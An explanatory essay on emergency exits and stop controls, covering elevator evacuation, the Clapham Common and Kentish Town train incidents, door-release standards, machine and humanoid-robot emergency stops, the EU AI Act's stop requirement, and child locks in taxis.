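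When a fire alarm goes off away from the elevator lobbies, machine rooms and shafts, the cars go first to the floor with the alarm. They take people directly to the exit floor and keep returning until they have answered every call. They then serve the two floors above and the two below. Signs in the lobbies show how long the next car will take, so people can decide whether to wait or use the stairs.

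Passengers have less choice once they are inside. Under a rule New York City adopted in 2015, elevators used for evacuation cancelled every floor button except the one for the exit floor, and passengers were told to stay in the car if it stopped to pick up others. The elevators also overrode security systems that would have blocked service to the floors being evacuated.

This arrangement ends if smoke enters the elevator system. When a detector that triggers Phase I goes off, all the cars in the group return to the recall floor and stop evacuating people. Anyone still upstairs then has to use the stairs, so these elevators supplement the stairs but don't replace them. During an evacuation, firefighters can take one car for their own use while the rest continue evacuating people.

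### When denying an exit is defensible

Keeping passengers in a stalled car is easier to defend when the danger outside is known and stable. An open shaft is always dangerous to anyone in the car, and the restrictor only has to respond to whether the car is near a landing. Staff at a European denied-exit desk have a much harder decision because smoke in a staircase can clear or spread within minutes.

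The code also keeps remote software from making this decision. Its 2022 edition was the first to cover off-site systems that control elevators over the internet. Brinkman and Robibero explain in *Remote Interaction Operation and Cybersecurity Is Codified* that these systems may call a car or change which floors are secured, but may not disable or override the safety devices and operations that the code lists. The code requires a way to disconnect these systems on site. But they may control anything the code does not list, so this protection depends on the committee having listed every device and operation that matters.

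The inside of the car must also be tolerable. It usually is, but a restrictor keeps passengers inside even if one has a heart attack or smoke enters the car. The shaft is still dangerous in those cases, but waiting may be worse. Suppose 10,000 cars without restrictors stalled, passengers climbed out of 100 of them, and one person fell to their death. Restrictors would then cause more deaths than they prevent only if more than one person in those 10,000 cars died waiting who could have climbed out safely. That seems unlikely in ordinary breakdowns, but a fire or an earthquake could make it more likely.

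Finally, passengers stuck between floors may have to wait for rescuers, however long they take. The code's section on emergency calls gives the operator 45 seconds to answer before the call goes elsewhere, but it sets no deadline for reaching the car. A delayed-egress door, by comparison, opens after its countdown even if nobody comes.

The wait for rescue matters most in a blackout, which can stall many elevators at once. Suppose people are stuck in 60 elevators across a city, and six crews each take half an hour per elevator. The last passengers would get out after five hours, but the backup power for their emergency call may run out after four. A standby generator can shorten the wait by powering a building's elevators down one at a time. In a building without one, the argument for keeping the doors shut depends on how many crews the city can send.

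## Train doors and passenger emergency releases

Passengers on a stopped train, like those in a stalled elevator, usually have to wait for someone else to open the doors. But a train may hold hundreds of people, and they may be able to see the platform they want to reach. On 5 May 2023, passengers on a train at Clapham Common station in London had no control inside the cars that would open a closed door. About 100 of them gave up waiting and climbed out through the windows and the gaps between the cars.

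### Clapham Common

*Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives a detailed timeline of an incident on a six-car Underground train carrying about 500 people. Smoke was rising from beneath the fourth car while the train stood at the platform. Seconds after the train set off, a passenger in that car pulled the emergency alarm.

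The effect of this alarm depends on where the train is. Between stations it alerts the driver, and the train carries on to the next station, where staff can help more easily. If any part of the train is still beside a platform, the alarm applies the emergency brake. This train had moved about 35 metres, so it stopped with two cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. The following times count from that moment:

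- After 54 seconds, a station assistant on the way down to the platform radioed the supervisor to report heavy smoke and ask for an evacuation of the station. Nobody answered.
- After about a minute, people on the platform tried to pull the doors apart. The doors opened 115 millimetres, enough to free a trapped bag, and no further.
- After 2 minutes 17 seconds, the assistant radioed for permission to open the doors from outside.
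- After 2 minutes 23 seconds, a recorded message told everyone to leave the station. Passengers began getting out through the doors between the cars.
- About 20 seconds later, someone on the platform broke a window with a tool. Passengers inside began breaking windows too.
- After 4 minutes 38 seconds, the assistant began opening the doors, having just received an instruction from the line's control centre.

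A few passengers reported minor injuries. Firefighters found no fire, and engineers concluded that the smell, and possibly the smoke, came from debris and rail-grinding paste heating on a brake resistor, which turns braking energy into heat. The outcome could have been worse, because the platform is only 3.7 metres wide and has an electrified track on each side. Another train happened to pull in on the far side 23 seconds after the first one stopped, which made a fall onto that track less likely.

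The driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening doors in the tunnel. Staff could override each set of doors with a valve, but only from outside the train. The rule book let station staff use the valves without permission in an emergency but did not define an emergency, and the assistant had always asked first, both in training and at work. The supervisor had gone to close the station gates and heard only part of one message. The assistant, who was standing next to the doors and could have opened them, spent 2 minutes 21 seconds getting permission, about half of the total wait.

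The driver asked the passengers in the fourth car what was wrong but could not hear them clearly. The driver then kept trying to reach a controller, who was busy with another incident, and made no announcement to the whole train for about four and a half minutes. The driver had assumed the smoke was "brake dust", the staff's name for a usually harmless smell that passengers at the station reported every week. The passengers on the train did not know about those reports. RAIB calls the driver's assumption a mistake, although the driver was right that there was no serious fire. An automated system that estimated danger from past reports would probably have reached the same conclusion, and would have reached it again when the smoke came from a real fire.

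RAIB found two direct causes. Passengers feared a fire and could not see staff doing anything effective about it, and they could not leave by the doors. London Underground had already had a similar incident in August 2013, when an alarm stopped a train as it was leaving Holland Park station after passengers noticed smoke and a burning smell. About 13 people climbed out between the cars before the doors opened. The company added the incident to its drivers' training, then dropped it in 2016 when it cut the annual refresher course from four days to one. The driver at Clapham Common started training in 2019 and had never heard of it.

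RAIB made three recommendations, covering procedures and training, learning from past incidents, and risk assessment. It did not recommend that London Underground give passengers an emergency release.

### Why the passengers did not wait

To explain the passengers' behaviour, RAIB drew on six publications about emergencies, from a 1984 study of why people leave during a fire to a 2023 simulation of how panic grows in dense crowds. It concluded that people in a crowd act on the information they have at the time. Climbing out of a train window is normally reckless, but it can seem rational to someone who smells burning and sees a platform a metre away. People also take cues from the reactions of those around them, so alarm can build, especially in a packed car, and may keep building until someone with authority explains what is happening and what to do. At Clapham Common, the only authoritative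 information most people could hear was the recorded message telling them to leave.

The assistant had told the supervisor by radio that passengers were "panicking". In July 2024, London Underground and specialists in human behaviour reviewed the video and judged that the passengers' actions were "logical, measured and mutually agreed responses to a felt sense of danger", according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail regulator. There is a case for keeping door controls away from passengers if they panic, but a prompt announcement may be enough to keep them on board if they are reasoning sensibly from poor information.

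To speed up calls for help, London Underground has required drivers since April 2025 to press the radio's mayday button whenever an alarm stops a train partway out of a platform. The company also told the regulator that the driver's first action was now to make an announcement to the whole train. But Stewart reports that the company had not changed its rule on the outside valve. In two incidents in 2024, drivers had moved trains with doors open after staff used the valve incorrectly, and the company wanted consultants to study the risk before it gave station staff more freedom to use it. In April 2025 the regulator still considered the recommendations on procedures and risk assessment open.

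### Kentish Town, where passengers could open the doors

On 26 May 2011, a commuter train carrying 700 to 750 people lost power between two London stations. According to RAIB's *Safety incident between Dock Junction and Kentish Town* (2012), a branch had lodged in the equipment that collects current from the overhead line. The air conditioning stopped almost at once. The front six coaches were in a narrow cutting and the last two in a tunnel. Unlike the Underground train, this one had emergency handles that let passengers open the doors.

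They first did so after 31 minutes, to let in air, which was sensible. Earlier research for the rail industry had predicted that a crowded train of this type would become uncomfortable within 40 to 50 minutes and intolerable within 70 to 90. It also predicted that open doors could keep the train tolerable for up to five hours, while opening the small emergency windows would make almost no difference.

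An interlock also stopped the train from moving while doors were open. A rescue train coupled on at 20:20, almost two hours after the breakdown, but passengers kept reopening doors that staff had closed. Any passenger could hold up the rescue by opening a door, and on a full train somebody is likely to do so. If each of 700 people has a 1 in 200 chance of pulling a handle in any ten minutes, the chance that nobody does is about 3%.

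At about 21:00 the driver switched off the interlock, with the agreement of the signaller and the company's controllers. By then, 30 to 40 passengers had decided to leave, and some were getting off when the driver moved the train a short distance to test the coupling. Staff helped them back on board. The train then ran to Kentish Town at up to 17 mph with at least two doors open and people standing near them. Several passengers had heat exhaustion, but none needed hospital treatment.

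The handles had worked as designed. The worst danger came when staff bypassed the interlock that made the handles safe to use. By then, passengers had spent two and a half hours with little air and almost no news. Both problems had fairly simple solutions. Older trains on the route carried screens that fitted across an open doorway to let in air without the risk of passengers falling out, but the company had not supplied them for this type of train. The public address system failed after about 45 minutes. Drivers could have restored it several times, for around seven minutes each time, by resetting the train's auxiliary systems, but the company did not know this.

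The three British incidents also give a rough idea of how long crowds will wait:

| Incident | What passengers noticed | Nearest way to safety | When passengers acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clapham Common, 2023 | Smoke and a burning smell | Platform beside the train | Began leaving after 2 minutes 23 seconds |
| Holland Park, 2013 | Smoke and a burning smell | Platform beside the train | Left within the first 4 minutes |
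| Kentish Town, 2011 | Heat, crowding and lack of news | Walk along the track | Opened doors after 31 minutes; began leaving after about two and a half hours |

Three cases are too few to set a limit, but they suggest that how long passengers wait before letting themselves out depends heavily on what they think the danger is and how close safety looks. The Kentish Town operator's policy required evacuation of a stranded train to begin within 90 minutes, which is late even when the danger is heat and useless when it is smoke.

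Waiting can also be fatal. On 12 January 2015, a Washington metro train with about 380 passengers stopped in heavy smoke in a tunnel just after leaving L'Enfant Plaza station. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the smoke to a prolonged short circuit in the power system. The driver asked to return to the station, but controllers had let the following train in, and the first train lost power before it could go back. Some passengers got out on their own and firefighters helped others. One passenger died and 91 people were injured, including some staff and rescuers. In the first two minutes, a passenger at Clapham Common would have found it hard to tell whether they were in this kind of danger.

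### What the American standard requires

The American Public Transportation Association (APTA) standard *Emergency Egress/Access for Rail Transit Vehicles* (2025) specifies the passenger control that the Underground train lacked. It covers new metro and light-rail cars, and older cars getting replacement side doors. Railways must follow it only where a law or regulation adopts it, and they may depart from it if they document an equally safe alternative.

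Each car must have at least two emergency exits on each side, no more than 30 feet apart. Opening one works as follows:

1. The passenger pulls a release near the door. This must take no more than 20 pounds of force and no key or special tool. The release may have a cover that sounds an alarm when someone lifts it.
2. The release unlatches the door, undoes any local lock and cuts power to the door's motor, so that the motor cannot hold the door shut.
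3. The passenger slides the door open by hand. This must take no more than 35 pounds, less than half of what an elevator door may require. The door needs a handle, a recess or a gap of at least 1.5 inches to give people something to grip.
4. The driver receives a signal that someone has used the release, and the car cannot move while the door is open.

The door must open without the car's electricity or compressed air, so the failure that stops a train does not also trap the people inside. It must have releases inside for passengers and outside for rescuers, and neither may require a key.

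The release must work when the train has stopped "by any means". APTA lists normal and emergency braking, a signal, automatic control, a derailment and a collision. The release must therefore work whether or not the stop was intended, even if the driver wants passengers to stay on board or the software is set to keep the doors closed. It is still a conditional override, since it need not open a door at speed. But the condition depends only on whether the train is moving, which passengers can usually check by looking out of the window.

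A circuit that blocks the release until it receives a "zero speed" signal could keep the doors shut after a crash that destroyed the sensor or its power supply. To meet the standard, designers need a circuit that stops blocking the release when it loses power. Someone might then open a door while the train is still coasting, so the standard also requires controls that prevent a moving train from continuing with a door opened this way.

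### When a railway may withhold the release

The same standard lets a railway restrict passengers' access to the releases. The railway must first assess the hazards and find that passengers would be in more danger if they let themselves out than if they waited for staff or rescuers. It must also have a procedure for quickly detecting and responding to emergencies. APTA lists factors to consider, including high-voltage rails, trains on the next track, the height of the doors above the ground, and whether the tunnel has a walkway.

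Leaving a vehicle can be more dangerous than staying inside. During the Wuhan robotaxi outage, for example, some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic. On an elevated track with no walkway, a railway could reasonably conclude that most people are safer on the train. But the exception depends on two judgements that railways can easily get wrong.

At the time of the Clapham Common incident, London Underground's risk model counted passengers escaping from confirmed train fires but not from suspected ones, so it underestimated how often people would try to get out. If a line had one confirmed fire and 50 alarming but harmless smoke incidents in ten years, a model that counts only confirmed fires would cover one of the 51 occasions when passengers might break out. It would also miss the harm of withholding the release, since people who cannot open a door may climb through broken glass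 or between cars.

The standard also sets no time limit for a quick response. At Clapham Common, the doors stayed shut for more than four and a half minutes, despite trained staff, a working valve, a radio and an open platform. A five-minute response may meet a railway's own targets, but passengers who smell smoke may start leaving after two minutes. A railway that withholds the release should have to show, in unannounced drills, that help arrives before passengers start leaving.

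A railway could also compromise by letting the release work only on doors that are next to a platform. APTA mentions circuits that block doors according to the train's location. At Clapham Common, such a system would have let people out of the rear four cars while keeping the doors in the tunnel shut, and those in the front two could have walked back through the train. But the system would have to detect the train's location. It would also keep everyone inside a train that filled with smoke between stations, as at L'Enfant Plaza, so passengers would need another way out.

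### Trains with no staff on board

In January 2015 and May 2023, a driver could at least look, listen and speak to passengers, but on an unattended metro these tasks fall to software and a control room. ORR's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) sets out what the British regulator expects of such lines.

Several of its principles would have helped in the incidents above. When a passenger sets off an alarm, pictures from the relevant camera should appear immediately on a controller's screen. Controllers must be able to speak to passengers in every car, and passengers must be able to call controllers. If this link fails in any car, the train must report an emergency. After a breakdown, the link must keep working for the length of the operator's worst foreseeable incident, which would rule out a public address system that stops working after 45 minutes. The operator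 must also have an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line.

That plan must be at least as effective as having staff on board. This is a weak standard on its own, since the trains in the Clapham Common and Kentish Town incidents both had a driver on board.

ORR is more cautious about doors than APTA. It describes "enabling" doors in an emergency, normally on the side with less risk, once the train is stationary and cannot move again by itself, but it does not say that passengers must be able to do this themselves. If someone opens a door without permission, the railway must still protect them from other trains and live rails. The train must make an emergency stop, controllers must receive an alert so that they or the system can stop other trains nearby, and the electricity supply must be cut. Nobody may restart the train until an authorised person has recorded the suspected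 cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

The international standard for driverless urban lines leaves more decisions to each railway. IEC (2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 62267, defines a door as closed and locked if passengers cannot open it, but notes that passenger doors can serve as emergency exits when there is a fire or dangerous fumes. Its list of possible safeguards includes door releases for emergency opening, emergency exits, emergency calls and smoke detection. It does not require a safeguard against every hazard. The railway and its safety regulator decide which risks they can tolerate after a risk analysis, so two lines can follow the standard and still give their passengers different controls.

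The driverless Copenhagen Metro tries to avoid stopping trains in tunnels. In a CFPA-E article, Lars Frisk of the engineering firm Rambøll explains that a train with a fire on board continues to a station if it can. He cites an American fire standard, NFPA 130, under which passengers must be able to reach safety within six minutes. At Clapham Common, the first doors opened with 82 seconds of a six-minute limit left. If a train has to stop in the tunnel, large fans blow out heat and smoke, and walkways with battery-powered lights and signs lead to the nearest station or emergency stairway. These walkways make it much safer for passengers to let themselves out, which weakens the case for withholding an emergency release.

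Copenhagen's metro has staff on hand, though its trains have no drivers. Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro* describes about 90 stewards, each patrolling about three stations during a shift, and a control room with at least five people on duty at peak times. *Customer satisfaction*, a page from the operator Metroselskabet, adds that staff are present around the clock and that the metro regularly holds full-scale emergency drills. Even so, a steward may be two stations away when a train stops. If a power failure stranded 20 trains at once, five controllers would each have to look after four trains.

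Many driverless lines also have screens with their own doors along the platform edge. If a train stops out of line with these doors, a passenger who opens the train door may face a glass wall. Hong Kong platforms have emergency doors at either end to let people through from the train, according to *Railway City*, a page by the government's engineering department, EMSD. They open with a push bar or lever.

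An automated train can still run with a door open. On 2 April 2025, a packed driverless train in Sydney travelled underground between Chatswood and Crows Nest with a door open (O'Sullivan, 2025, *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train*). The operations centre had tried and failed to fix the door remotely, and two employees stood beside the doorway until the train stopped. The British principles would forbid such a journey because they allow neither software nor a person to start a train whose doors are obstructed and not proven closed and locked. As at Kentish Town, people near the doorway depended on an interlock that did not keep the train still, although in Sydney staff guarded the doorway.

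The strongest objection to a release that works as soon as a train stops comes from Copenhagen's plan. A burning train might pause at a signal on its way to a station, and one frightened passenger could then strand everyone in the tunnel by opening a door. A short fixed delay, like the 15 seconds on a shop's back door, would give a controller time to announce that the train is about to move. If the train is still stopped when the delay ends, the door should open, regardless of any advice from the controller or the software.

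## Emergency stops on machines and robots

The red emergency-stop button on a factory machine must work whatever the machine is doing, unlike a train's emergency door release, which need not work until the train has stopped. But the button guarantees only that the machine stops. That may not free a person caught in the machine, and for some robots stopping is itself dangerous.

### What the button must do

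The main international standard for these buttons is ISO 13850. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary by a seller of standards, lists its central requirements:

- A single human action, such as hitting the button, starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides the machine's other functions.
- The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand.
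- Resetting must not restart the machine.

Suppose a worker on a packing line sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller and presses the emergency stop button. Someone at the far end, who cannot see the colleague, then resets the button. The line stays stopped because restarting it takes a separate action.

Each button also has a "span of control", which may be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. If the button on the packing line stopped the roller but not the conveyor feeding it, boxes could keep pushing against the trapped worker.

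An emergency stop button works without anyone having to show that the emergency is real. This is easier to accept in a factory than on a train, because a false alarm in a factory usually means some lost production and doesn't strand hundreds of people in a tunnel. CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2015) exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The button helps only after someone has noticed the danger, so it supplements guards and sensors rather than replacing them.

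### Three ways to stop

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes what happens to the power in each:

| Category | Power to the motors | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Yes |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Yes |
| 2 | Kept on during and after the stop | No |

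The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment, according to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manual. Suppose a heavy saw blade would coast for 40 seconds after a category 0 stop, but its motor could brake it in 4 seconds in a category 1 stop. Category 1 is safer here, although it relies on the motor and its controls working for those 4 seconds.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by a sensor maker, confirms that category 2 is not permitted for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation. A machine that still has power can move again if its controls send the wrong command.

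### When cutting power is dangerous

Cutting the power to a walking two-legged robot makes it fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety rules mostly assume that a machine without power is harmless. The researchers, who work for Siemens, built a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moves small cubes between two stations. An emergency stop works as follows:

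1. Someone presses the button, or crosses a light beam on the open side of the area.
2. A safety-certified controller outside the robot detects this and sends a stop message over a wireless link.
3. A program on the robot's own computer receives the message and tells the balancing software to halt.
4. The robot stands still, using power to keep its balance, until someone resets the system.

If the wireless link fails, a timer runs out and the robot should also stop and stand.

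Engineers can calculate how reliable the first two steps are. In a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, the equivalent parts have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 19,000 years of continuous use. That design then cuts the power with two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches), which engineers can also certify. The humanoid has no contactors, and its last two steps depend on balancing software that has no accepted failure rate, so Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole stop can be certified.

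They tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1. But while the robot stands under power, the stop looks more like category 2, which is not allowed in an emergency. To meet the definition of category 1, the robot would have to reach a position that is stable without power, such as sitting, and then switch off.

Other researchers are trying to predict whether a robot can stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that monitors whether the robot would "survive the stop" if someone pressed the button now. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a stopping controller and two networks that estimate its chance of success. If recent estimates from both networks indicate that an upright stop is feasible, the robot attempts one. Otherwise it switches its joints to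 a damped mode, which resists movement, and falls.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement, so about 1 stop in 28 failed. It succeeded more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, but became much less reliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second. The overall success rate is impressive for a robot that may be turning or running, but far too low for a safety device. A person next to the robot cannot be sure whether pressing the button will make it stand still or fall towards them.

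Standards for humanoid robots are at an early stage. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that the field lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) devotes a chapter to stability. Aaron Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, describes that report as a roadmap rather than a standard, and says it calls for new tests of stability and of how robots fall.

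The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft has reached committee consultation. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid helping someone at home. It also excludes robots that a person steers continuously by remote control.

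### Stopping a machine and getting away from it

If two rollers pull in a worker's hand, the emergency stop keeps them from pulling in the arm, but the hand stays trapped until someone separates the rollers or turns them backwards. ISO 13850 does not cover reversing a machine, although reversal can be part of an emergency stop. However, *EN ISO 13850* (iTeh Standards, 2015) requires that the stop not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people. The 1996 edition already included this principle (ISO, 1996).

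Robot grippers complicate emergency stops. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a power failure not cause a machine to drop what it is holding, so a gripper might use a spring to stay closed without power. This protects a worker standing under a 20-kilogram casting, but if the gripper has closed on a worker's wrist, cutting the power leaves the wrist trapped. A gripper that opens when it loses power would free the wrist but drop a casting. Designers can keep the spring and add a manual release that a trapped person can reach with their free hand, so that the person decides when to open the gripper.

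A person can also be shut inside a machine. The Regulation requires designers to prevent this or, if that is impossible, to provide a way to call for help. A call button is then enough, as in a stalled elevator. The Regulation sets no time limit for rescue, but it requires the manufacturer's instructions to explain how to rescue people immediately and gently. Machines that people enter for work such as maintenance must also have openings large enough for rescue equipment.

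If workers could reach a dangerous part of a fenced machine before it stops, the Regulation requires the gate to stay locked until the danger has passed. The lock protects people outside, but it also blocks the way out for a worker inside with a robot that is still moving. An emergency stop inside the fence would help, and a handle that opens the gate from inside would let the worker leave even if the robot failed to stop.

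### Machines that move by themselves

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes cars and most rail vehicles. Like ISO 13850, it requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. It also requires that the stop not create additional risks.

The rules on stop controls, however, do not apply to the "travelling function" of mobile machines. Machines with a driver must have brakes and, where safety requires it, an emergency brake with a fully independent control. An autonomous machine, such as a driverless warehouse truck, must stay inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The Regulation therefore does not guarantee a pedestrian in the truck's path a button to stop it, although a manufacturer may fit one. If regulators treat walking as travelling, the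 emergency-stop rule might apply to a humanoid robot's arms but not its legs.

Under the Regulation, a remote supervisor can only start or stop an autonomous machine or move it to a safe position. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule would prevent a supervisor from stopping a truck whose camera has just failed. The Regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself and forbidding it to operate when the supervisory system is inactive.

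A humanoid that collapses in a power cut seems to break the rule that losing power must not create a hazard. But where current technology cannot meet an objective, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. It is unclear how strictly regulators will apply this to walking robots.

### Whom Article 14 protects

Under the EU's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". High-risk systems include certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components in some regulated products.

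The rule is not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and changed how it will reach machinery:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its emergency-stop rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for high-risk AI in products such as elevators and medical devices |
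| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, so the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

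Article 14 is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of anyone an AI system might harm, but it gives the controls to the overseer. An ISO 13850 button, by contrast, works for anyone who can reach it. If an AI system moves a patient on a hospital treatment table, a stop button in the next room could satisfy Article 14 even if the patient cannot reach it. The patient would then depend on the technician to notice the problem and act in time, and the technician might wait for permission, as the station assistant did at Clapham Common.

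Stopping an AI system may also not undo what it has already done. If the table has pinned the patient's arm against a rail, halting the software will not necessarily move the table back.

### Why the stop should not depend on the software

In a simple emergency-stop circuit, pressing the button interrupts the current that holds a contactor closed. A spring opens the contactor, and the motor loses power. Many modern machines have a safety controller between the button and the contactors, as in the Siemens reference design. The controller also runs software, but this software is separate from the program that operates the machine. With two contactors, one can still cut the power if the other sticks.

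The button can instead send a request to the program that operates the machine. Pull-over buttons in robotaxis work this way because the driving software has to find a place to stop. The weakness is that someone may be pressing the button because of what the program is doing, and the stop still depends on that program.

Suppose a stop button works through a machine's control program and fails once in 1,000 presses when the program is working properly. Suppose also that 30 of 100 emergencies happen because the program has frozen or malfunctioned, and that the button fails in half of those. It would then fail in about 15 of the 100 emergencies. A button on a separate circuit that fails once in 1,000 presses, regardless of the software, would fail an average of 0.1 times. Tests done only while the program is working properly would show the two buttons to be equally reliable.

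An emergency stop that works independently of the controller is more valuable when the controller uses AI, because engineers cannot test a learned controller in every situation and an update may change how it behaves. The update does not change how a contactor cuts power to the machine. Yet Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the stop to be independent of the AI, so a stop command that the AI system has to carry out might satisfy it.

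Ding and colleagues' humanoid shows how hard it can be to make an emergency stop independent of the control software. The program that receives the stop message runs on the same onboard computer as the balancing software, so one crash could disable both. As a compromise, the button could tell the software to sit the robot down and also start a separate timer. After five seconds, a contactor would cut the power, whether or not the robot had sat down. If the software had failed, the robot might fall, so people would have to stay far enough away that it could not land on them.

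## Child locks in cars, and releases that children can work

A child lock in a car stops whoever sits in the back from opening the door, and that person usually cannot reach the control. Parents use it to keep small children from falling out, but it can also trap an adult, which is why India has banned it in taxis. Lawmakers have required manufacturers to provide a way out of refrigerators and car trunks for children who shut themselves inside.

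### How a child lock differs from an ordinary lock

In many cars, the child lock is a lever or key slot on the edge of each rear door, hidden when the door is closed, according to *Car Door Child Safety Locks*, a page by the safety organisation KidsAndCars.org. When the lock is on, the inside handle won't open the door, whether the car is moving or parked.

The ordinary door lock is separate from the child lock, and a passenger in the back can often undo it with a button on the door. If the child lock is on, this frees the outside handle but not the inside one. The passenger can then lower the window and reach out to open the door, or climb through to the front. If the driver has also locked the rear windows, the passenger can only climb through to the front.

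Some cars once had a third kind of lock, meant to stop thieves who break a window and reach in. Turning the key further than usual disabled both the inside handle and the lock button.

| Lock on a rear door | Inside handle | Outside handle | Can someone in the back undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock | Blocked | Blocked | Usually |
| Child lock alone | Blocked | Works | No |
| Anti-theft double lock | Blocked | Blocked | No |

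The US rules are in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 206. In 1987 the road safety agency, NHTSA, allowed BMW's double lock because the standard then required an inside control only for locking the door, not for unlocking it. A 2007 amendment, in force since September 2009, requires a control that does both. In a January 2009 letter, NHTSA told a lock manufacturer that double locks would no longer comply, but that child locks would stay legal because they disable only the handle and leave the lock control working.

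That follows the wording of the standard, but an adult in the back seat may be equally stuck in both cases. If only the child lock is on, however, a passer-by can open the door from outside.

Section S4.3.1 of the standard requires the lock control for a rear side door to be within easy reach of either the driver or the person sitting next to the door. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a control that only the driver can reach. This is convenient for a family, but a taxi passenger might prefer a control they can reach themselves.

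### Why one pull is not enough

The same section requires separate actions to unlock a locked rear door and to work its inside handle. A similar rule has applied to new cars and light trucks in the US since 1968. In many cars the two actions are pressing a button and pulling the handle. In others, the first pull on the handle unlocks the door and the second opens it. NHTSA confirmed in January 2008 that this double pull complies, but that a handle that unlocks and opens a rear door in a single pull does not.

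The separate actions are meant to stop people from falling out of a moving car after something knocks or catches the handle. In April 2009, NHTSA explained to a company that these actions should show "a definitive decision, or intent" to unlock the door and get out. The company wanted to fit ambulances and fire engines with two emergency levers, one for a latch at the top of the door and one for a latch at the bottom. The levers were about four feet apart, so a seated person could not reach both at once. NHTSA accepted them because someone was unlikely to work both by accident.

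Unlike the two-action rule for cars, fire codes generally require a door to open with one motion and no special knowledge. Requiring two actions makes sense on a motorway, where the danger is outside the car, but the rule also applies when the car is parked and smoke is coming from the dashboard. A passenger who doesn't know to pull twice may think the door is locked, which is a particular problem in a robotaxi because there is no driver to ask.

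The double pull is also better at preventing accidental opening than at restraining children. It keeps the door shut if a bag strap catches the handle once, but a bored three-year-old may tug the handle ten times. A child lock keeps the door shut even then, and it has no good substitute on a family trip.

### Taxi passengers and hostile drivers

According to the police account in Universal Hub's *Woman able to escape laughing ride-share driver*, a woman in Boston ordered a ride through an app one evening in 2021. The driver was acting strangely, so she asked him to stop and let her out. He stopped, but the child locks were on in both rear doors. She screamed and banged on the glass. He began climbing into the back, laughing from time to time, and she slid past him into the driver's seat and escaped through the front door. WHDH's *Uber driver accused of trapping woman inside car in Brighton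 arraigned* reported that he faced a kidnapping charge and that a court released him with an order to stay away from her. These are police allegations, not trial findings.

Boston police advised passengers to check for child locks before getting in. NBC Boston pointed out that the levers are usually small, dark and hard to see at night. A passenger would also have to inspect the edge of the door before she had reason to distrust the driver. The check doesn't help with an electronic child lock like Kia's, which someone can turn on with a button after the doors have closed.

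Some drivers use the lock with good intentions. In a comment on the Universal Hub story, one wrote that they kept the child locks on and let passengers out when it was safe, because passengers generally don't look for cyclists before opening a door. Lexus's Safe Exit Assist addresses the same danger, but passengers can override it, whereas this driver's passengers have to wait to be let out. They also can't tell a careful driver from a dangerous one until they try to leave.

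India's Ministry of Road Transport and Highways ordered that child locks in taxis be disabled from 1 July 2019, in a letter to state transport departments titled *Deactivation of Child Lock System in Taxis*. It said criminals may misuse the locks, especially against women. The order applies to passenger vehicles for hire with up to eight seats besides the driver's, according to Autocar India's *Child locks to be disabled in all transport vehicles from July 2019* (2018). The issue had reached the national media after a taxi driver in Bengaluru used a child lock to trap a woman in his car in 2017 and harassed her.

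The Indian state of Karnataka acted sooner. Udayavani's *Cabs directed to disable child locks by Jan 16* (2019) reported that on 10 January the transport department ordered that every cab, old or new, have its child locks disabled and get a certificate from a regional transport office within six days. The state had already changed its rules to deny permits to cabs with child locks. A society of obstetricians and gynaecologists had also gone to court to have the locks scrapped, arguing that crimes against women in taxis had increased and that passengers should not be "at the mercy of the driver".

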